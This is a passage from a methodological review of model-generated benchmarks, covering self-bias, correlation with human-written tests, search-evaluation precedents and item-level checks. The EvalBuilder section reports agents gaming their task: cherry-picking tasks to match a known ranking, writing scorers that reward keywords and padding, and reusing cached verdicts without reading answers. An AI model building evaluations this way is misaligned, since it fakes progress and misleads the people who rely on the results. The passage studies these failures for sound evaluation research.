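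Self-bias was smaller in languages that the models know well. Gemini and Claude showed almost none when they wrote chat prompts in English and Korean and graded the replies. The paper describes the bias in these languages as near zero, but GPT-4.1's was −0.205 in English and −0.208 in Korean, about the same as its −0.218 in Bemba.

These results apply only partly to question-answer benchmarks. A translation test like this one has no answer key, so it can't show the effect that *SILENCER* found to be the largest. The measure also compares each model's ranking of itself with the rankings given by two peers, which have biases of their own. Suppose three models are equally good, and each ranks itself first and the others in random order. Each model's average rank would be 2.5 on its peers' lists and 1 on its own, which gives a self-bias of −1.5. Yet each model has placed itself only one rank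 above the fair average of 2.

Self-bias matters less when the tested models differ widely in performance, or when the model that wrote the test is not among them. The Bemba tests written by Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three weaker open models in the same order.

Newer studies of grading also find self-bias, though its size varies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research and describes the effect as small, uneven and mostly due to style. It cites a comparison using pairs of equally good answers, in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

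A judge may also favour models related to it. *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing in mixed languages, compared scores from GPT-5.6 Sol with human ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated two other GPT models about as much as it overrated itself. Removing its scores for GPT models did not change the ranking. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found that judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own families.

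### When the author's family does no better

*BenchBench* had models from eight families write computer science questions and answer one another's. The own-family gap is a family's accuracy on the questions it wrote minus its accuracy on the other families' questions. The last column shows how easy each family's questions were for all the models together.

| Family | Own-family gap, percentage points | Average accuracy on the family's items |
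|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | 89.6% |
| Gemini | +1.8 | 90.7% |
| Doubao | +1.5 | 89.4% |
| Llama | +1.0 | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | 88.2% |
| Grok | +0.2 | 88.0% |
| Qwen | −3.1 | 84.6% |
| Claude | −9.1 | 85.7% |

The two families with negative gaps also wrote the two hardest sets. *BenchBench* warns that a gap may reflect difficulty, and the last column allows a rough correction for this. Qwen's items were about 4 points harder than the average of the other sets, which more than explains its gap. Claude's were about 3 points harder, which leaves a gap of roughly −6 points unexplained. That estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points because Claude answered only 243 of its own items. With the same correction, the other seven families fall within about 1.2 points of zero.

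The gaps may be small partly because the pipeline had already discarded items that a model flagged as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. If self-bias comes mainly from wrong keys, this step would have removed much of it.

Several studies with newer models also find little or no advantage from writing the questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialKnowEval*, took 100 technical passages for which Qwen-Plus had already written 300 items, and had Claude Opus 5.5 write another 300 from the same passages. They tested 12 models on both sets. The two Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on Qwen's items than on Claude's, while the other ten scored 0.5 points higher. The difference is −2.6 points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.1). A self-bias of 0.058, the average that *SILENCER* found in language understanding, would be about +4 points here, well above that range.

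Comparing questions that two models wrote from the same passages controls for the subject, and having other models answer them controls for difficulty. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) shows why the second control is important. Three models wrote 560 questions each about business data. A Qwen model got 21% of the Qwen-written questions right and about 25% of the others. The Qwen-written questions were also harder for models from other families, so this gap alone doesn't show a disadvantage. After a correction for difficulty, the average advantage on questions from a model's own family was −0.4 points, and no family had a significant advantage.

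A model family can also look favoured simply because its models are good. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about motives, models from the families that helped build the benchmark scored 5.9 points higher than the rest. Their lead was no larger on the model-written tasks, so the difference probably reflects general ability.

Models can have almost no advantage on their own family's tasks on average, while one model has a large advantage. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had models from many families write tasks for AI agents that use online tools. On average, models scored 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks, but GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Its family may have written easier tasks, or the scoring may have helped. The researchers build each task from an agent's successful run and replay the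 recorded results of its tool calls, so a tested agent that takes an entirely new route fails. This would favour models that work in the same way as the model that wrote the task. When the researchers removed each model's own-family tasks from its score, GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, and the rest of the ranking barely changed.

Writing the test can even put a model at a disadvantage. In *AutoSciBench*, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write tasks and attempt their own, and the pipeline revised tasks that were too easy for the model that wrote them.

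| Tested model | On Opus 4.8's tasks | On GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% | 78.9% |

Opus trails Sol by 15.2 points on the tasks Opus wrote and leads by 3.4 points on the tasks Sol wrote. Each model does worse than the other on its own tasks, as expected when a pipeline selects for tasks that their author fails.

Other models from the same families as the two task writers were not at the same disadvantage. Four other GPT models scored 13.6 points higher on Sol's tasks than on Opus's, while four other Claude models scored only 4.0 points higher on Sol's. Eight models are too few to establish a family advantage, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for a good part of the difference. But the figures suggest that a pipeline can put the model that writes the tasks at a disadvantage and still help the rest of its family.

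The low figures from 2026 do not refute *SILENCER*. BenchMaker writes questions from a description of the task, so the actor must work out each answer itself, and its mistakes go into the key. In *IndustrialKnowEval*, the actor takes the answer from a passage, and scripts and people then check the items. Both practices should leave fewer wrong keys for the actor to match when it is tested. None of the newer studies repeats *SILENCER*'s separate measurements of style, choice of questions and keys, so it is unclear whether today's models would show the same pattern without such checks.

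### Choosing an actor when its own family will take the test

The simplest precaution is to choose an actor from a model family that is not being tested. This does not guarantee neutrality, because models from different companies share many of their mistakes, and a tested model that resembles the actor could still have an advantage.

If every strong model family will be tested, the builder can have several of them write equal shares of the items. In the example at the start of this section, suppose B is one of five models writing items, and it matches 80% of its own wrong keys but only 5% of those written by the other four. It then matches 20% of all wrong keys and its score falls to 83%, so A leads again with 86%. The builder can also compare each pair of models using only the items that neither family wrote. This removes the direct advantage and keeps the comparison fair, because both models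 answer the same questions.

If the only suitable actor belongs to a tested family, the answer keys need the most attention. A key that the actor takes from a passage or calculates with code depends less on what the actor learned in training. *SILENCER*'s results suggest that letting the actor review its own keys achieves little, even when it can see other models' answers, so a model from another family should decide whether each key is right. For free-text answers, *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, sensibly bars judges from scoring models from their own company.

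A builder can also test for self-bias by having a second actor write items from a sample of the same passages, as Wang and colleagues did. With 300 items from each actor, their estimate had a margin of error of nearly 4 points. A test of that size can detect a bias as large as the one in the opening example, where B gained 7.5 points by matching its own wrong keys, but it could easily miss an advantage of a point or two. If the top models on a leaderboard are only a point or two apart, the builder would need several thousand items or an actor from outside the competing families.

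## Agreement with human-written benchmarks

To show that a generated benchmark is good, builders usually run the same models on it and on a human-written benchmark. If both benchmarks rank the models similarly, the builders conclude that the generated one can replace the human-written one.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose four models take both tests:

| Model | Human-written test | Generated test |
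|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 44% |
| C | 60% | 48% |
| D | 30% | 20% |

Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves. For each model, take the distance of its score from the average on each test, x on the human-written test and y on the generated one. Then:

Pearson = sum of xy / √(sum of x² × sum of y²)

The result is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0.96 in this example.

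Spearman's correlation uses only the models' ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties:

Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

B and C change places, so the sum of d² is 2 and Spearman is 0.80.

Kendall's correlation is the difference between the number of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests and the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here five of the six pairs agree, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

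A single swap therefore gives 0.96, 0.80 or 0.67, depending on the measure. Every model scored at least 10 points lower on the generated test, but this does not affect any of the three values.

### What builders report

| Generated test | Human-written test | Models | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *YourBench* | Seven MMLU subjects | 8 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| BenchMaker | MMLU-Pro | 12 | Not given | 0.967 |
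| BenchMaker | HellaSwag | 12 | Not given | 0.958 |
| BenchMaker | MATH | 12 | Not given | 0.935 |
| Majurski and Matuszek, five actors | Twelve question sets | 13 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Majurski and Matuszek, one actor | Six MMLU-Pro subjects | 13 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

*YourBench* generated its copies of the MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each. It tested eight models, ranging from Llama 2 7B, which averaged 50% on the original questions, to Qwen2.5 72B, which averaged 85%. The models ranked in the same order by average score on the copies. Some of the averages printed in the paper don't match the subject scores beside them. The printed averages give a Spearman correlation of 0.93, but averages recalculated from the subject scores give the published 1.00.

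The paper also reports a Spearman correlation of only 0.30 when each model's score in each subject counts as a separate point, and suggests that results for single subjects are noisy. The subject scores instead suggest that the correlation is low because the relative difficulty of the subjects differs between the original and the copy. Within each subject, the correlation between the two versions is between 0.81 and 0.98. But social science was one of the easiest subjects in the original and one of the hardest in the copy, while virology was easier in the copy for seven of the eight models.

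Yuan and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of 0.966 for BenchMaker across its three comparisons. Ten of their 12 models are open models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the other two are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Plus.

Majurski and Matuszek had models write new questions about passages from 12 existing question sets, then compared models' scores on the new questions with their scores on the human-written ones. The third version of their paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.91 and a Pearson correlation of 0.74, and earlier versions gave other figures. The Spearman correlation compares the models' averages over all the sets, while the Pearson correlation treats each model's score on each set as a separate point.

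The human questions used for comparison were partly model-written. Llama-4-Maverick had rewritten most of them so that they made sense without the passage, and models had supplied the wrong options. Maverick's own questions also agreed best with this baseline, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92, although the researchers report that using other models for the rewriting made little difference.

The Spearman correlation depended heavily on the choice of actor. For multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 0.25 with Llama 3.2 3B to 0.92 with Maverick. For open-ended questions, the five actors together reached only 0.61.

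### How a bad test can rank models correctly

Wrong answer keys can lower models' scores without changing their ranking, as was mostly the case on HLE. The table shows the expected scores of five hypothetical models on a four-option test with some wrong keys, assuming that a model that misses the true answer picks one of the other three options at random.

| Model's true accuracy | Score with 30% wrong keys | Score with 60% wrong keys |
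|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 38% |
| 75% | 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 46% | 32% |
| 45% | 37% | 29% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% |

In both cases, the expected scores have Pearson and Spearman correlations of exactly 1 with the true accuracies. With 1,000 items and 30% of the answer keys wrong, neighbouring models are 9 points apart, and chance will almost never reverse their order. Models with similar accuracies are harder to separate because label noise shrinks the gaps between their scores.

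The social science scores in *YourBench* look much like this. Six of the eight models scored 83% to 92% on the original questions but 49% to 52% on the copy. The formula for label noise predicts all eight scores to within 2.5 points if we assume that 45% of the copy's items are faulty, that models match 5% of the faulty keys, and that the other items are as easy as the originals. Sound but harder questions could produce the same scores, so this fit doesn't show that the keys are wrong. The rank correlation for this subject is 0.88 under either explanation, so a builder can't use it to choose between them. The human check in *YourBench* used questions about other documents.

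BenchMaker's results on MATH also show that correlation and correctness can move separately. Faithfulness is again the model judge's corrected score.

| Version of BenchMaker | Faithfulness | Pearson with MATH |
|---|---|---|
| A simple prompt | 0.665 | 0.687 |
| With steps that add variety | 0.623 | 0.778 |
| With checks on the questions and keys | 1.019 | 0.838 |
| With steps that add difficulty | 0.930 | 0.935 |

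The checks raised faithfulness by 0.40 but the correlation by only 0.06. The steps for variety and difficulty each raised the correlation by more, although faithfulness fell each time. The gains might have been different if Yuan and colleagues had added the steps in another order, but a builder who judged the pipeline by correlation alone would have thought the checks were its least valuable part. Similarly, most of *SILENCER*'s gain in correlation came from pooling several models' benchmarks, which did not correct their wrong answer keys.

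A test can fail in an obvious way and still keep much of the models' ranking. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such easy questions for Majurski and Matuszek that every model scored close to 100%. The Pearson correlation with scores on the human-written questions was 0.28, but the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.75.

### Agreement about the wrong subject

A strong model tends to do well on most tests, so two tests can rank models alike without measuring the same knowledge. Psychologists therefore check both that tests of the same ability agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different abilities agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to the model rankings from 56 benchmarks.

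In *YourBench*, model scores on the generated law questions have a Spearman correlation of 0.976 with scores on the human-written law questions. They have the same correlation with scores on the human-written nutrition questions, which is higher than the 0.929 for the generated nutrition questions. With only eight models, the difference between 0.976 and 0.929 means little, but these correlations provide no evidence that the generated nutrition questions test nutrition.

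The order of the models is also easy to guess. In the overall *YourBench* ranking, the two large models released in 2024 ranked highest and the two small models from 2023 ranked lowest, as they probably would have on a test of almost any subject.

### How many models, and how far apart

A test that ranks four models at random has a one in 24 chance of producing a perfect Spearman correlation. With eight models the chance is one in 40,320, so luck can't explain the whole *YourBench* ranking, but it could explain the order of models with close scores. On the copies, the models ranked second to fourth scored 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3%, and the fifth and sixth scored 66.6% and 66.2%, each with a standard error of about one point. If the models within each of these two groups were equally good at such questions, they would still land in the published order one time in 12.

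The correlations are also uncertain. BenchMaker's correlation of 0.967 across 12 models has a standard 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.99. Even that interval is too narrow, because the models are not independent. They include two versions of Vicuna 7B and two of Phoenix 7B. A Spearman correlation of 0.91 across 13 models has an interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.97.

A generated test can't be expected to agree with a human-written one more closely than the human-written one agrees with itself when it is rerun. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared its rankings with those from Stanford's HELM project on the same benchmarks. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on four others where answer format affected the grading. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so swapping two adjacent models would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Still, the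 same questions can evidently produce different rankings when another team runs them.

### The precedent in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about this kind of evidence for longer. They use test collections, which consist of documents, search queries and judgments of how relevant each document is to each query. The judgments serve as an answer key.

In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) had language models write both the queries and the relevance judgments. They used these to rank 31 search systems from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and compared the result with a ranking based on real queries and human judgments. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.857, which means that about 7% of the system pairs were in opposite order.

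GPT-4 and the human assessors agreed far less on individual judgments. On the synthetic queries, they gave a document the same grade on a four-point scale only 55% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was 0.26. Most of these differences evidently averaged out over many documents and queries.

The researchers also tried a simpler key that counted only the passage from which the model had written the query as relevant. The Kendall correlation fell to 0.157. Human assessors had found more than 70 documents per synthetic query that were at least related to it, so this key penalised systems for finding good answers that were missing from it.

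The collection was also not fully automatic, despite its name. Experts removed queries that looked unreasonable or had too many or too few relevant documents, and kept 31 of 97.

Later work often found similar agreement. According to *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), studies of model judgments typically report a Kendall correlation above 0.85, although the models tend to give higher grades than people do. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a large comparison in which the correlation was high overall but lower on individual topics. On Portuguese collections, the rankings were similar under some measures of search quality but not under others.

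Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined one of the strongest results of this kind, a Kendall correlation of 0.89 over 75 systems. Among the top 20 systems it was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in a different order. The system ranked first under the model's judgments was fifth under the human ones. Part of the drop may be chance, because people had judged only 27 queries and the human ranking of close systems is uncertain. But the order at the top matters because developers who want to show an improvement usually have to beat the best systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the more general objection that adding systems of widely different quality raises the correlation, even if the judge can't separate the best ones.

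Another objection is that the evaluation can be circular. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) pointed out that a model able to judge relevance can also rank search results. A search system built on the judge will share its mistakes, so the judge will count them as correct. Clarke's team submitted a system designed to exploit this, and it ranked fifth under the model's judgments but 28th under human ones.

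Clarke and Dietz also simulated every system using the judging model to reorder its results. Reordering improved search quality by human standards, so developers would have a good reason to do it. But the Kendall correlation fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under the model's judgments but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human ones.

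Rahmani and colleagues found little or no bias towards systems that used the same family of models as their collection. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) later found that systems based on language models scored higher under synthetic judgments. A high correlation measured before developers adapt to a test may therefore not last. Question-answer benchmarks could become similarly circular if developers train models on questions and answer keys from the same source as the test.

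### EvalBuilder's test on unseen models

*EvalBuilder* sets a harder test than the studies above. Its agents build cheaper substitutes for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures work at the command line, and the substitutes must also rank models that the agents haven't seen. Each agent has 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and the code that scores them. It can see how seven models performed on the original benchmark and can run those models on its own tasks, but three other models stay hidden.

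After the agent submits its benchmark, a program collects fresh answers from all ten models and scores them with the agent's code. The main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the agent's benchmark puts in the same order as the original. A random order would average 50%.

| Agent | Terminal-Bench, all pairs | Terminal-Bench, pairs with a hidden model | SWE-bench, all pairs | SWE-bench, pairs with a hidden model |
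|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 75% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 42% | 62% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62% | 58% | 40% | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 33% | 43% | 32% |

Five of the ten substitutes had a pairwise accuracy below 50% over all pairs. A random order of ten models would have a pairwise accuracy between about 26% and 74% in 95% of cases, and every overall result is inside that range. Each agent made only one attempt at each test, so the differences between agents are uncertain too.

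Agreement had looked much better during construction, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute for SWE-bench reached 90% on the seven visible models. It fell to 55% with fresh answers from the same models. The agent had searched a larger pool for nine tasks whose scores happened to match the known ranking. It then added 31 tasks on which, by its own account, all the visible models scored the same, to reach the minimum size. The final version had 50 tasks, but much of the ranking may have depended on those nine.

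Other failures were in the scoring code. For SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 wrote a scorer that rewarded keywords and answer length. The researchers tested it with answers that contained only the right keywords, an empty function and padding, and these received high scores. In GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench set, some tasks had a reference answer but no scoring rule, so any non-blank answer received 0.1. The differences between models were 6% as large as on the original test.

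Fresh answers don't expose every fault of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7's scorer for SWE-bench stored some earlier verdicts under the task and the model's name, and could apply them to new answers without reading those answers. The scorer's 68% on pairs with a hidden model also doesn't show that it gave all three hidden models the same score, and so ranked none of them against each other.

A substitute benchmark can give scores close to the original's but rank the models differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute for SWE-bench came closest to the original scores, with an average error of 3 percentage points, but put only 43% of model pairs in the right order. An agent can adjust its scoring to match the average and spread of the known scores without learning anything more about which model is better.

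These poor results don't contradict the high correlations of BenchMaker and *YourBench*. The agents had to predict performance on long programming tasks from short ones, and the ten models were all recent and capable, with no weak model like Llama 2 7B to make the ranking easier. The original test is also an imperfect standard, since OpenAI found flawed tests in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified. A substitute with sound tasks could score lower on accuracy because it doesn't share those flaws.

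### When there is no human benchmark

Builders can make this comparison only where a human-written benchmark already exists, which is where they least need a new one. Schmidt, for example, had no equivalent actuarial test to compare with *ActuBench*. A builder in this position has to assume that a pipeline that worked on MMLU subjects will also work on actuarial problems.

Majurski and Matuszek faced the same difficulty when they generated questions from recent documents. They compared the model rankings produced by questions from two research papers and found a Spearman correlation of 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones. The method therefore gives stable rankings, but both sets of questions could share the same faults. For example, when Yuan and colleagues reworded the MATH instructions for BenchMaker's simplest version and generated a second test, the two generated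 tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.991 with each other, but the correlation with the human-written problems was only 0.687.

A partial substitute is to compare the generated test with human material on a related task. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) checked the subject tasks of a library cataloguing benchmark, made from model-written documents, against passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and against real catalogue records. The rankings of models carried over to the human material better than their scores did, so he recommends the benchmark for comparing models and not for predicting their accuracy on a real catalogue.

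A low correlation between a generated benchmark and a human-written one doesn't show which is at fault. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* notes that if human labels are the standard, researchers can't detect when a model's labels become better than the human ones. A generated benchmark with fewer wrong answer keys than the original could rank models with similar scores more accurately and therefore correlate less with the original.

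## Checks without people, and what a small human sample adds

Without a comparable human-written benchmark, a builder has to judge a generated one by its items. Automatic checks differ in how much they rely on something other than the models' judgement. A program that recalculates an answer key relies on arithmetic. The pattern of right and wrong answers across many models reflects how those models answer an item rather than how they judge it. Asking one more model whether an item is sound adds the least, because that model may miss the same flaws as the actor and the evaluator.

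### What a program can confirm

In one GSM8K problem, a $20,000 car loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year," and the task is to find its price after three years. The worked solution reaches the answer key's $7,400 by subtracting 21% of the original price, $4,200, three times. But a constant percentage rate normally applies to whatever value is left each year, which gives about $9,861. A program can confirm that 20,000 − 3 × 4,200 is 7,400, but that doesn't show that the solution used the calculation the question calls for.

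In another problem, four girls raised $750, $430, $700 and $300, so the correct total is $2,180. The solution adds $400 instead of $300 and gets $2,280. Rechecking the sum would not reveal the error, because the addition is correct, but a new program written from the question alone would.

But a model usually has to write that program, and if it misreads the question the same way the actor did, it will reproduce the wrong key. A solver can prove that a set of conditions has exactly one solution, but a model must first translate the question into those conditions, and it can misread the question then too. In *AutoCodeBench*, every reference program passed its tests, but reviewers still found about one problem in eight faulty.

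Programs that grade answers can also introduce errors. A GSM8K problem about popsicles and ice cream has the answer $7. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote the amount in the same style as the question lost the point.

### Discrimination

An item's discrimination is the correlation between success on that item and the score on the rest of the test. In the table below, 1 means a model's answer matched the key. The last item is the dam question, whose key wrongly lists 1962 as the year the dam reached its present height.

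| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Dam item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discrimination | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.53 | −0.87 |

Models A, B and C correctly answer 1987 but get no point, because the answer key wrongly gives 1962. Models D and E get the point because they misread and answer 1962. Since D and E score lowest on the other questions, this question's discrimination is negative.

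Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that sound items should not behave like this, given two assumptions. The total score has to capture everything the test measures about a model, and a model's answers to different items have to be independent once its ability is fixed. Success then follows the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

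probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On every item, the probability of a correct answer rises with the model's ability. A model that succeeds on one item is therefore more likely to succeed on any other, so a sound item can have negative discrimination only by chance.

Real benchmarks often measure more than one ability. A sound question about Thai customs in a mathematics test could favour models that are weak at mathematics. The correlations stay positive if models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, and if no ability lowers the chance of answering any item correctly.

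Some wrong keys escape this check. If every model misses an item, the scores on it don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything. If good models make the same mistake as the actor, the item appears to discriminate well. For example, if A, B, C and D all answered 1962 and only E answered 1987, the dam item's discrimination would be 0.71 even though its key is wrong. This is a particular risk in generated benchmarks, because the model that produces the wrong keys may resemble the models being tested.

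### How often the flags are right

Truong and colleagues tried the method on nine benchmarks, each with answers from 40 to 91 models. They measured how strongly success on each item correlated with success on the others, then had reviewers with relevant expertise inspect the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the flagged items (42 of 50) were faulty. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K items as invalid, so 50 items picked at random from that set would contain only four or five of them. The new review found 16 invalid items that the earlier one had missed.

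The 84% is the share of flagged items that were faulty, so it doesn't measure how many faults the method missed. On GSM8K, three related statistics were each used to rank items by how suspicious they looked, and faults were common near the top of each list and much rarer further down. The three statistics also flagged different items, and none caught every fault. The count of faulty items includes grading errors like the one with "$7.00", so the method may be less successful at finding wrong answer keys alone.

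The flags became more reliable as the researchers added models, especially from more developers. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes and can hide a fault. Few builders of a new benchmark will have that many models. With ten models, a single item's discrimination has a standard error of about 0.3, so a sound item can easily get a negative value and a defective one a positive value.

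The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K items, along with several models' graded answers. People found 30 of these items invalid: 28 had grading errors, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. The paper gives o1's precision, the share of its flags that were right, as 98%. But with only 30 invalid items, precision would be 100% with no false alarms and at most 97% with one, so the figure is more likely the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. A judge could reach 98% on that measure while missing both the ambiguous item and the wrong key.

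### BenchBench: 16,669 items from competing actors

*BenchBench* uses program checks, answer patterns and a model's opinion to assess questions that models wrote. The researchers first summarised the topics and terms of four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and want). Six models then wrote questions to fixed quotas for topic, difficulty and format. There were nine sets in all, some in Chinese and some with images. Two more models wrote questions for the English computer science set.

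A panel of ten models, or twelve for English computer science, answered the items. Programs marked most answers by exact, numerical or algebraic matching, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the remaining 22% or so. The programs compare answers with the key but do not test the key itself, so a separate model judge reviewed the question, the key and a few of the panel's answers, and flagged items that were ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly keyed. The pipeline removed these items, along with those that broke format rules or could not be marked. This eliminated about 11% of the 16,669 items and left 14,893.

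The table covers the six actors that wrote items for every set. *BenchBench* calls the rejected items "broken". The last column comes from a human audit of a sample.

| Actor | Broken items | Mean discrimination of the rest | Fatal flaws in human audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 0 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 1 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 0 of 25 |
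| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 2 of 25 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 0 of 22 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 2 of 25 |

An actor's share of broken items correlates with its mean discrimination at −0.62. The researchers conclude that many seemingly hard tests are hard because of ambiguity and unstable keys. The pipeline had removed the broken items before measuring discrimination, so this explanation holds only if actors that write many detectable faults also write many that the filter misses.

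That is plausible, but six actors are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.95 to 0.39, and without GPT-5 mini the correlation shrinks to −0.15. On the English computer science set, with eight actors, it is 0.04. The evidence is also thin for the finding that models good at answering questions are only somewhat better at writing them (rank correlation 0.37).

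### Why 97% agreement can mean little

For the audit, two people independently checked 150 items for fatal flaws, and both finished labeling 146. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five of those (3.4%), and they agreed on 97.3%.

These figures imply that both people flagged one item, only one person flagged each of four others, and neither flagged the remaining 141. They agreed almost perfectly on which items were fine, but of the five items that at least one of them flagged as flawed, they agreed on only one.

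When defects are rare, two people who each flag a few items at random will usually agree, because both pass nearly everything. In this audit, each person flagged three items on average. Random flagging at that rate would produce about 96% agreement, barely below the observed figure. A reviewer who passed every item without reading it would have agreed about 98% of the time with one who read them.

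Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement was 2.74% and the expected disagreement was 4.04%, which gives an alpha of 0.32. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Gwet's AC1, the correction that the *YourBench* developers used, would be about 0.97 rather than 0.32 for the same 146 pairs of verdicts, because it assumes much less agreement by chance when one verdict is rare. Both values are calculated correctly, but they can give very different impressions. A builder can avoid the problem by publishing the counts, since "one of five flagged items in common" is harder to misread than 97.3%, 0.97 or 0.32.

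The two people also rated each item from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.02 on whether the key was correct and −0.88 on ambiguity, where they disagreed more than if they had rated at random. The researchers attribute the low agreement to different personal standards and to most ratings being near the top of the scale, and they rely only on the fatal-flaw labels.

Those labels do not show whether the automatic filter works, because they include only five flaws across six actors. Across the actors, the share of fatal flaws had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the share of broken items, but the confidence interval runs from −0.57 to 1.00. The correlation with the share of items that had negative discrimination was 0.40, with an equally wide interval.

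In a larger audit, three biologists assessed 200 question-answer pairs to test the filter in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* The estimated chance that the filter's rating was at least as good as a randomly chosen expert's was 94% for relevance, 96% for clarity and 100% for centrality. Agreement among the experts, measured by AC1, was between 0.93 and 0.99. If the experts gave nearly every pair top marks, a filter that gave every pair top marks without reading it would also have scored well. The three criteria also don't cover whether the answer key is correct.

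### Model judges beside human reviewers

In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to turn existing labelled datasets into new tests on request. They used it to build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, covering text, images and sound. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote and reviewed the items.

Two people then checked 50 items from each benchmark, 800 in all. They judged whether each item used its source material ("evidence correspondence") and whether it tested the intended skill ("task alignment"). An item failed if either reviewer failed it. The average pass rates were 99.1% and 99.6%, which means seven items failed on evidence and three on alignment. GPT-6.1 Sol and ByteDance's Seed-2.1-Turbo scored all 3,200 items on these two criteria and others.

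Xiong and colleagues sensibly look only at the low marks, leaving out the many items that everyone liked. One person failed most of the items that the other failed, and both model judges gave most of those items the lowest score. This is better evidence than a high overall agreement rate, but there were only ten failures. The evidence criterion is also much weaker than entailment, because an item passes if some specific information in the material helps with the question, even if the material doesn't support the answer key.

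People separately checked the answer keys of all 3,200 items with help from GPT-6.1 Sol and found 98.2% of the items correct, leaving 59 faulty. The true number may be higher, because the same model had written the items. On a benchmark about visual details, people accepted 96% of the items, but the model judges gave answer validity an average of 90.1 out of 100, their lowest score for any benchmark. Either the judges were too strict or the assisted reviewers were too lenient.

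Approval by another model would have added little on the geography benchmark, where people found seven faulty items. In the published scores, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from different companies, each disagreed with the answer key on only three of the 200 items, so each must have matched it on at least four of the seven faulty ones. Some of these items may have had a second defensible answer rather than a wrong key, but a model that compared its own answer with the key would still have passed every item where the two matched.

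### What a random sample buys

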